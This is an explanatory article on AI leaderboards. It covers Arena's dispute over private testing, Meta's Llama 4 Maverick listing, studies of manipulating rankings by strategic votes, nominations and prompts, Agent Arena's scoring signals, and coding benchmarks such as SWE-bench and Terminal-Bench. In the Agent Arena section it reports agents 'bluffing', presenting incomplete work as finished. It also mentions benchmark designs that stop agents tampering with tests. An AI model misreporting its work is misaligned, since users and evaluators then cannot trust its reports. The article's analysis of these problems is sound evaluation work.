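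Arena also objected that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed set of prompts, using an AI judge and no human votes. The published abstract now states that the gain was on ArenaHard. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the gap in their scores was not evidence of a fault in the ranking.

The sharpest disagreement was over a simulation of how much a company gains by testing many versions. The researchers gave inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers had assumed the scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as fresh votes arrive. That estimate is plausible, because the rule of thumb for Arena's margins (680/√n)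 implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 equal versions would then score about 14 points too high.

A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a spread of about 27 points, far more than chance produces at that number of votes. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from the assumption that the versions really differ in strength. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending Arena, accepts that real differences exist but treats them as harmless, arguing that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model.

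Arena is right that luck explains little of a well-established score. But the argument about real differences between versions assumes that the version Arena's voters like best is also the best model. If that version is only the best adapted to those voters, private testing helps a company optimise for the leaderboard.

Arena denied that it gave large companies special access. It wrote that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It added that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Academic laboratories ran no private tests, which is consistent with either side's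 account, as they may not have known about the option or may have had nothing to test.

Arena said the shares of battles were unequal because it chose to show visitors the best models more often, whoever makes them. This gives visitors better answers, but it also gives the most data to the companies already ahead.

Arena said in its defence that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this policy lets a company discard its disappointing results unseen, an objection that went largely unanswered. The public learns that one version scored well, but not whether the others scored 5 points lower or 100.

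### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

Besides selection bias, a leaderboard score can mislead when a company releases a different version from the one it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, but the one people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

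More votes would not have corrected this mistake, because they would have measured the wrong model ever more precisely.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control lowered that version only from second to fifth, so it probably also won votes through features that style control did not measure. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality, since many of the models in between had similar scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks Maverick 15th of 101 models at release on an index of many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, but this suggests that Maverick was a respectable model that was advertised misleadingly.

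Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions and said early technical problems with running the model had caused the uneven quality users noticed. Those problems may account for some complaints, but they do not explain why Meta quoted a score for a different version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta had failed to explain that the score did not apply to the freely available model.

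### What Arena changed

Under its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena would not list a model like the experimental Maverick unless Meta were about to release it. A developer seeking an early listing must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it available within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test again. LMArena's policy of September 2025 had no such rule. The written confirmation applies only to these early listings, so it does not cover every model that a company tests anonymously and releases later.

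For those models, the main safeguard is the preliminary label on their scores. Arena first promised this label only when a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and it would have stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously before release but does not say how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label. That number affects how much luck from private testing stays in the score. If Arena pooled 3,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of that luck would remain.

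Singh and colleagues had asked for more than this. The table compares their main demands with Arena's rules a year later.

| Demand in 2025 | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers can withdraw unreleased models and receive the results privately |
| Set a strict limit on private versions | Developers can test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
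| Set clear criteria for retiring models | Arena publishes a list of retired models, but the criteria remain broad |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |

A developer therefore can no longer stop the test of a public model once it begins, but it can still test many private versions and release the one that scores best. Arena also still shares the conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so a developer that tests more versions can collect more data about what Arena's users ask and prefer.

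Arena has a financial reason to keep these laboratories happy, because they are among the customers of its fast-growing business, which sells analyses of users' judgements. None of the studies discussed here shows that a customer received a better rank in return. Arena generally defends its fairness by saying that all developers follow the same rules and that anyone can audit the board. But it does not publish the scores of withdrawn models, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats private tests even-handedly.

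### Why a rank depends on unrelated models

Even if every company entered only one model, the order of two models could depend on a third. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a link between the Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. Earlier research had found that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes of people with different tastes amounts to ranking by Borda count.

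Take 100 voters, of whom 55 prefer model B to model A. With only these two on the board, B ranks first. Now someone adds model C, which resembles A but is slightly worse. The 45 voters who like A best rank the models A, C, B, while the other 55 rank them B, A, C. Suppose each voter judges every pair once:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
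| A | – | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| B | 55 | – | 55 | 110 |
| C | 0 | 45 | – | 45 |

When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks by total wins, so A now comes first. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, and B would still beat A in a direct contest. Theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Adding C can change the order of A and B only because a single strength per model cannot explain everyone's votes, as in the earlier example of three models with contradictory results. This happens even without cheating. Fleisig and colleagues recalculated the ranking from a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, leaving out whole model families. Depending on which family was present, another company's model could move by up to four places relative to the rest. Chance explained some of these movements, since leaving out a family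 also leaves out many votes, but not all of them.

### How far manipulation could move a model

Fleisig and colleagues then tried to manipulate models' rankings in the same data in three ways. For strategic voting, they added dishonest votes, including votes for weak models over a target's strong rivals. For strategic nomination, they added up to 10 copies of a model that the target usually beat but that did well against the target's rivals. For strategic prompting, they added battles in a language in which the target already did well, without any dishonest votes. For strategic voting and strategic prompting, they added at most 10,000 battles, about 10% of the data.

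| Method | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Strategic voting, recalculating scores after each vote | 20 places |
| Strategic voting by a simpler rule | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting combined | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models climbed more than 10 places under the combined method, and strategic nomination alone usually moved a model by one to seven places. The models that moved most easily tended to sit just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, so a few points were enough to pass them all. Strategic prompting could change some ranks with only 500 extra battles. One Reka model rose from 33rd to 18th through prompts in Hungarian.

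The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's Text board has more than nine million votes, so 10% would be over 900,000. Some of Arena's specialist boards are much closer in size to the test data, so they are easier to manipulate.

A new model's score can also be easier to manipulate than the board's total vote count suggests. Carbon led the Text board in November with 4,262 votes and a 7-point lead over second place. About 85 extra wins against evenly matched opponents would have raised its score by another 7 points, assuming all 85 votes got past Arena's filters. A laboratory would risk a scandal for a small gain, but a trader with money on Kalshi or Polymarket might pay to change a model's rank by one place.

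#### When three votes change the winner

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, published in May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi found that even fewer votes could change the ranking. They estimated how much each vote in a dataset affected the ranking, changed the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to put a different model first.

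These figures mainly show that narrow leads are unreliable. An outsider cannot reverse or delete other people's votes, and the few votes that matter are easy to find only with the full dataset. Random changes to votes barely affected the overall order. Three votes could decide first place because the top two models were almost level, so a reader could reasonably have treated them as tied.

The researchers also used a stricter test, counting the changes needed to put the lower of two neighbouring models ahead by more than both margins of error. Across their datasets, this took 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, it meant reversing 12 votes instead of one, still a tiny share of the 57,477 votes. Margins of error therefore help against deliberate manipulation but do not prevent it, because they account only for chance variation in honest votes.

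Removing a model had broader effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and all its battles from the Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one by 10 places. This gives some support to the earlier complaint about quiet removals, although Arena normally stops showing a retired model but keeps its past votes.

Before these studies, as Fleisig and colleagues recount, two groups had shown that attackers who identified the anonymous models could vote for their favourite. Angelopoulos and Chiang of Arena co-wrote one of those papers, from 2025, so the company has known about the weakness for some time. Min and colleagues (2025) went further by using votes on battles in which the favoured model did not appear. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests on several datasets, their own method needed about 74 votes to move a chosen model past a given rank, compared with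 92 for Min's.

#### What the live site adds

The two 2026 studies altered stored votes, so their fake votes never had to pass the checks on the live site. Arena filters votes, tries to block bots and limits votes from each internet address. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate the live rankings, and their main results on strategic voting assume that the attacker has already identified the models. Strategic nomination would also be hard, because an attacker would need Arena to list up to ten near-copies of a model. The results are best read as what could happen if the defences failed, and neither study documents such a failure.

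Arena could limit the largest gains from nomination by changing its scoring. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models, based on a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru's elections. Political scientists have documented successful tactical voting and nomination in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count, but the same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru. On the Arena data, the new scoring reduced the largest rise due to nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

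Strategic prompting is harder to stop because every vote can be sincere. Someone trying to influence the ranking could ask hundreds of different questions in Hungarian, always pick the better answer, and look much like an enthusiastic Hungarian visitor. Arena could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that a large number of one kind would count for less. It would then have to decide how much Hungarian, mathematics or small talk should matter in an overall score, and that decision alone would move some models up or down.

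## Arena's rankings for coding and for agents

A claim that a model is "first at coding on Arena" could refer to any of four boards, and even specialists confuse them. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a vote on finished websites, but Arena (2026) uses that name for the coding part of its Text board, where models answer only in text.

### What the user sees on each board

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks for an online booking page. What she can judge depends on the board.

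| Board | What she gets | What counts | What she may not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena, Coding category | Two text answers containing code | Her vote | Whether the code runs, unless she tries it |
| Code Arena WebDev | Two working pages she can click through | Her vote | How well the code is organised |
| Code Arena Fullstack | Apps that can also have a database and log-ins | Her vote | Whether one customer can read another's bookings |
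| Agent Arena | One agent that works on the job over many steps | Her reactions and the agent's errors with its tools | Whether the agent really finished everything it claims to have finished |

Agent Arena's ranking opened on 4 June 2026. Fullstack followed on 2 July, when Code Arena gained databases, log-ins, links to outside services and a way to put an app online, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The Fullstack ranking appeared on 28 July.

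Code Arena voters judge whether an app works, how easy it is to use and how closely it follows the request, according to *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*. None of the four boards directly scores maintainability or security. A salon's booking page with its prices, layout and booking rules mixed together in one long file can look identical to a well-organised one until somebody has to change the prices. A security hole is even easier to miss, because the salon owner would have to think like an attacker to find it. Since August, Agent Arena users have been able to connect their own code on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, and see every change the agent makes, though this helps only those who can read code.

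Votes on working web pages seem to separate models more clearly than votes on text. In ITHome's tables for 16–22 November, the leader of the WebDev board was 186 points ahead of the model in 30th place, which implies that it would win 74% of their battles. On the Text board, the leader was 45 points ahead of 30th place, which implies a 56% win rate. Perhaps people guess less when they can click a button and see that it does nothing. Models may also differ more at building web pages than at everyday chat.

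The May figures for the Coding category look more like the Text board's. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 1,563 points, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that costs about a sixtieth as much, had 1,498. With a 65-point gap, Gemma would win about 41 of every 100 votes against Claude.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

In Agent Arena, each user works with one agent, and Arena compares models across many sessions. It has no battles because a job that takes an hour and dozens of commands would be tedious to judge twice.

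First, Arena randomly chooses the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, at the start of each session. According to Arena (2026), the user never learns the model's name, even after giving feedback. With the same method, Arena can also vary other parts of the agent, such as its tools or harness, and estimate each part's effect separately, but at launch it varied only the orchestrator.

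Arena then looks for signals of how the session went. Arena (2026) began with five:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbered explicit complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many more commands the agent needed after one failed through its own mistake. Bash is a command line, where an agent runs programs by typing instructions.
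- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, a term from medical trials for the difference that a treatment makes. The treatment here is the choice of model. If *Y* is the outcome on one signal and there are *K* models, the effect of model *m* is

effect(*m*) = average *Y* with model *m* − (1/*K*) × the sum of all *K* models' averages

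If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, the average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. In practice, Arena gives recent sessions more weight and reports a 95% margin of error. Its headline figure, net improvement, was originally the plain average of a model's effects on all the signals.

Every figure therefore depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. If a fourth model that completes 80% of its tasks is added, the average rises to 65% and the first three models drop to +5, −5 and −15, even though their performance hasn't changed. This makes net improvement a poor measure of progress over time. Claude Opus 5 (High) had +12.19% on 13 August (Arena, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (High) had +13.86% in late November, but the second figure is relative to a different and probably stronger group.

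Praise has a large influence on the ranking, even though it is one of five equally weighted signals, because models vary far more in how much praise they get than in how often users confirm success. In the week of 16–22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 8.3 points, with both in their strongest setting. Fable's effect on praise was 69 points and Opus's was 41. Divided by five, that difference accounts for about 5.5 points, or two-thirds of the lead. Praise was also the noisiest of the user signals, with a margin of 12 points either way for Fable.

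### Why random assignment helps, and where it stops helping

Over thousands of sessions, random assignment gives each model a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, and of patient and impatient users, so a consistent difference in outcomes probably comes from the model. If users chose their own models, experienced developers might give their hardest bugs to the most expensive one. It would then fail more often than a cheap model that people used for simple scripts, and look worse in a table of success rates.

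Arena makes one exception that could weaken this protection. When a response is likely to fail and leave a session broken, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. Unless it counts the switch against the first model, that model's ranking won't reflect some of its worst responses.

Random assignment also can't correct a signal that measures the wrong thing. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. If the salon owner believes the agent and clicks "approve", the incomplete work counts as a confirmed success. Arena checks for such false claims separately, in its Alignment Index.

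Other signals depend on how software interprets what users write. Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, far too many for its staff to read, so software has to classify a message like "fine, leave it" as either accepting a fix or giving up. Classification errors would matter most if they were more common with some models than with others.

The overall Agent board also covers much more than coding. Of that week's 160,480 tasks, 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging. Most of the rest involved work such as research, planning, documents and images. The board's coding category is more useful for readers who care about software.

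### Three revisions in seven weeks

Two of the original signals, steerability and bash recovery, covered only moments when something had already gone wrong. A strong model might reach such moments only on very hard jobs, while a weak one reached them on easy jobs too. So the moments Arena compared were not alike, even though it had assigned the sessions at random.

On 30 September, Arena changed how it scores steerability. The old score was the share of mistakes a model fixed after being corrected, regardless of how often it needed correcting. Suppose one model needs correcting on 10 of 100 turns and fixes half of those mistakes, while another needs correcting on 40 and fixes three-quarters. The second model would have scored higher, 75% to 50%, even though it left 10 mistakes unfixed and the first left only 5. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so models also get credit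 for being right the first time. Repeated corrections lower the score more than a single correction that the model resolves at once. Arena said that the newest frontier models had needed fewer corrections and that the old score had not reflected this, which implies that the change helped them.

On 12 October Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures failures per command. The old score gave a model no credit for never making a mistake. It also counted the next successful command as a recovery, even if that command had nothing to do with the original problem.

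Arena also had trouble detecting the failures. Its rules sometimes flagged searches that correctly found nothing, and missed errors when an agent chained several commands and a later one hid the error. Arena now uses a language model to assess what each command was for, what happened, what caused any error, and whether the agent fixed it within the same command.

This is where the score most clearly depends on another model's judgement. Using a judge is probably an improvement, because an empty search is a failure only if there was something to find, which a simple rule can't determine. But the judge can make mistakes. Counting failures per command also means that an agent could lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands, without doing the difficult parts any better. Arena reported that many models shifted after the change, but named none of them in its announcement.

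On 18 November, Arena updated its definitions again and introduced the Agent Arena Index. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Its scores run from about 1,000 to 1,500 instead of being percentages above or below average. The scores come from sessions with a single agent, so although they look like the ratings on Arena's voting boards, a gap between them doesn't imply a particular win rate.

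The movements around that date are hard to interpret. ITHome (2026) put Fable 5.2's net improvement at 30.48% for the week of 9–15 November, and it was 27.44% a week later. Its steerability effect fell from 32.9 to 24.2 points, while that of Opus 5.5 (Max) fell only from 18.4 to 17.9. New models joined in the second week, but a higher average would lower every model's effect by the same amount, so it can't explain why Fable's fell so much more. The new definitions may be responsible, or Fable, which was still new, may have done worse in its later sessions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen dropped from 5th to 9th, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 7th to 6th although its score barely changed. The margins of error for places 5 to 10 overlapped in both weeks.

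### The same models on different boards

The next table compares ranks in the week of 16–22 November. The first three columns come from ITHome's tables, supplemented by Arena's own Text board, and the last comes from the Coding Index. The Text column covers all kinds of chat. The table omits Fullstack because Arena's list of boards on 22 November did not include it. The labels High, xHigh and Max show how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

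| Model | Text | WebDev | Agent, all tasks | Agent, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | below 10 | below 10 | below 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 (High) | 6 (High) | 3 (High) | 4 (xHigh) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 (High) | 2 (Max) | 2 (Max) | 2 (Max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 (Max) | 1 (xHigh) | 1 (Max) | 1 (Max) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | below 15 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
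| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 29 | 17 | 24 | 24 |

Based on the boards' scores, Carbon would win about 53% of chat battles against Fable 5.2 but lose about 58% of web-page battles. Voters had almost no preference between Carbon and Argon, the two Gemini models at the top of the Text board, in chat, but Carbon is well ahead on every board that involves building something. Their Text ranks therefore don't show a difference that matters for software.

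Some of the disagreement comes from the settings. Opus 5.5 ranks second among agents in its Max setting, with a net improvement of 19.1%, but eighth in High, with 13.9%. Its fifth place on the Text board is for High, so comparing that with its second place on the agent boards mixes the effect of extra reasoning with the effect of the task. The harness can also differ. Code Arena has separate entries for some OpenAI models running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

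Time may also help explain Fable's lead. Its median coding task took an hour, compared with 17 minutes for Carbon and 26 for Opus 5.5 (Max). An hour of checking and rewriting can raise a model's rank on an agent leaderboard, but a visitor waiting for a chat answer is unlikely to reward it. Fable 5.2's median coding task was also expensive, at $33.11. That is almost twice the $16.98 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.2 has a lower list price, at $8 instead of $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it reads and $40 instead of $50 per million that it writes.

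Fable's lead also depends on which signal matters to the buyer. It is 107 points ahead of second place on the Coding Index, but on task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) leads with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Sonnet's median cost per task was $8.38. On these figures, someone who mainly wants the job finished has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable. Someone who expects to supervise the agent closely might still prefer Fable, since its advantage must come from the other signals, which include how it responds to corrections.

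### Arenas that run the code or sit inside an editor

Researchers have built other arenas to see whether better voting conditions change the results. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) let users run the code from two anonymous models and try out the results before voting. The site supported ten programming languages and collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, about 4,700 of them with usable votes.

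The researchers then asked language models to predict those votes. Most models predicted them better when they saw the results of running the code along with the code itself. This suggests that running a program reveals qualities people care about that are hard to find by reading the code. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers compared judgments with and without the results only for models, not for people.

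*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes from programmers during their daily work. It is a code editor add-on that offers two completions from different models as a developer types, and the developer accepts one or ignores both. By the time of the paper, it had served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 choices.

The resulting ranking differed from those of existing evaluations, and the researchers attributed the difference to more realistic tasks. Preferences were similar across programming languages but varied considerably with the type of task, so a team choosing a model may need to consider its kind of work more than its language. These votes have an advantage over ordinary Arena votes because the developer has to use the code she accepts. But she usually accepts a few lines within seconds, before running them, so her choice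 is weak evidence of whether a whole program works.

Even a user who runs a program may not notice that it wastes resources. The salon's calendar might open instantly with 20 test bookings and freeze with 20,000 real ones. PerfArena, from November 2026, measures speed and memory use, which software can record more accurately than a voter can judge.

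## How a coding benchmark produces a score

Coding benchmarks score models with automatic tests instead of votes, which removes the influence of taste and formatting. A voter trying out a salon's booking page may never notice that two customers can book the same slot. An automatic test would catch this every time, but only if somebody had thought to write it. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks, on luck, and on the harness and machines that run the model.

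### From a bug report to a pass or fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2x)/(x − 1). SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added a test that checks whether the function returns the right expression. OpenAI presents this as an example of a good task because the user's report shows exactly what is wrong and the test checks for only that problem.

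The agent receives the user's report and SymPy's code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which the agent runs a command or edits a file, sees the result and chooses its next step, until it submits its work or uses up its token budget. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the developers' fix.

The agent's code must then pass two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which check the repair, failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which check for new damage, passed both before and after the fix. An agent that repairs kernS but breaks another function scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that does nothing. An agent that succeeds on 400 of the 500 tasks has a resolved rate of 80%.

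Researchers also call this rate pass@1, because it estimates the chance of success in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has tried a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that repairs kernS in 3 of 10 attempts has a pass@2 of 53% (1 − 21/45) and a pass^2 of 7% (3/45) on that task.

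The gap can be just as wide over a whole benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt on average (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The pass@5 figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts is right. The benchmark does this with hidden tests, which a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have.

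### Who chose the tasks, and how

To select the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers, who first had to pass a trial. They reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the bug report was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. A rating of 2 or more from any one developer excluded the task. This rule, together with other problems the developers flagged, excluded 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. From these, OpenAI selected the final 500, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

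The tasks are still mostly small repairs. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. A model could fail all 45 and still score 91%.

In 2026 OpenAI found design flaws and contamination in SWE-bench Verified and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. SWE-bench Pro covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and its makers keep some tasks private, including tasks from companies' own code. LiveCodeBench instead collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training ended. SWE-rebench applies the same idea to software repair by regularly collecting recent issues from GitHub.

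Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to finish, which need not involve fixing a bug. Each task has an instruction, an isolated workspace and a test script. In one task from an early version, quoted by Epoch AI, the agent has to fit curves to a laser measurement of graphene and save the peak positions in a file. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven domains, and the finished work could be a database, a mathematical proof or a music score. Agents can use the internet but are instructed not to look for solutions there. Terminal-Bench also copies the finished files to a separate workspace for grading, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

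### Recent scores

In 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tested Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) on SWE-bench Pro and measured a score of 87.1%. The score fell to 73.0% when Cursor restricted the agent's access to published answers.

Terminal-Bench's scores fell sharply when version 3.0 introduced harder tasks. Vals AI has archived version 2.0 as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well (*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, last updated in June 2026). The ranking company Artificial Analysis now runs version 4.0. In September it moved its main index from the Terminus 2 harness to a simpler one, mini-SWE-agent, according to a copy of its announcement in the newsletter The Code. It also tests models in their developers' own harnesses for a separate index. In OpenAI's harness, Codex, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 56% for GPT-6 Astra and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models lead the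 table in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Version | Model | Harness | Score | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 73.2% | Vals AI, June 2026 |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.8% | Terminal-Bench, 2026 |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench, 2026 |
| 3.0 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 33.8% | Terminal-Bench, 2026 |
| 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 56% | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
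| 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | probably mini-SWE-agent | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |
| 4.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | probably mini-SWE-agent | 65.2% | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |
| 4.0 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | probably mini-SWE-agent | 64.1% | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0 and 37% on version 4.0, both times in Codex. The newer version is not much easier, so most of the rise in scores since the summer probably comes from better models.

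Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place is surprising because it ranked only 24th for coding on Arena's agent board in November. Terminal-Bench scores only the finished files, while Arena's board also depends on how users react during the task, so a model could do well on one and poorly on the other. Kimi's lead is also very small for a benchmark with so few tasks.

### What a one-point lead is worth

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample of all the bugs that somebody might want fixed, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is

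1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 3.5 percentage points either way, so its success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The margin of error is much wider on small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight of the earlier tasks, which would leave 66 if it added none. With one attempt at each of 66 tasks, a score of 67% would have a margin of about 11 points, so the 3-point gap between first and third place is very weak evidence of which model is best.

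Comparing two models takes a different calculation. If each had faced its own random set of 500 tasks, only a gap of about 5 points would be good evidence that one was better. Benchmarks give all models the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, because a task that both models solve or both fail does not favour either. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Suppose model A alone solves 25 tasks and model B alone solves 20. A leads by five tasks, or 1 point, and the margin on that lead is about

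1.96 × √(25 + 20) / 500 ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6 points, about half the margin for separate sets of tasks but still far more than A's one-point lead. Even if A solved every task that B solved and five more, the evidence would fall just short of the usual standard. If two equally good models disagreed on five tasks, the chance that one of them would win all five is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, and researchers usually require less than 5%. A one-point lead from one run of 500 tasks can therefore never meet that standard, so it is reasonable to treat neighbouring ranks as tied.

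Readers need task-by-task results to test whether chance could explain a gap between two models' scores, but few leaderboards publish them beside the ranks. Without them, it is safer to assume that a gap of 2 or 3 points on 500 tasks may be due to chance.

### The same agent on a second try

Part of the error comes from the agent, which may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified by testing three open models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each combination ten times. Across these 60,000 attempts, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

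One of their tasks was to make a small addition to Django, a Python framework for websites. Two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens. In the next few words, the model planned to "search for" the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its addition in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. The researchers had set the model to choose its most likely next token every time, which in theory makes runs identical, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware and software can still change a token.

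Repeating the benchmark averages out this kind of luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to performance on the same 500 tasks, and repetition helps much less in estimating how an agent would do on other bugs. Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested, scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Ten runs would narrow its overall margin of error only from about 4.2 points to 3.7, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks.

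### How much the harness contributes

According to Epoch AI, switching harnesses changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than any other choice in setting up the test.

The harness affects scores even when the evaluator stays the same. On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together. Scores improved "significantly", although Epoch does not state by how much. It retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Anyone who compared Epoch's January score for one model with its March score for a newer one would have credited the newer model with gains that came from the upgrade.

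Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows that a harness can also change how models rank. It lists several models both in Terminus 2, a harness that works with any model, and in a harness from the model's developer.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% ± 2.6 | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% ± 2.9 | 70.7% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 |

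When both models run in the Terminus 2 harness, Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 8 points. When each runs in its own company's harness, Claude leads by 3, though a gap that small could be chance. Gemini scored lower in Google's harness than in Terminus 2, so a company's own harness doesn't always give its model the highest score.

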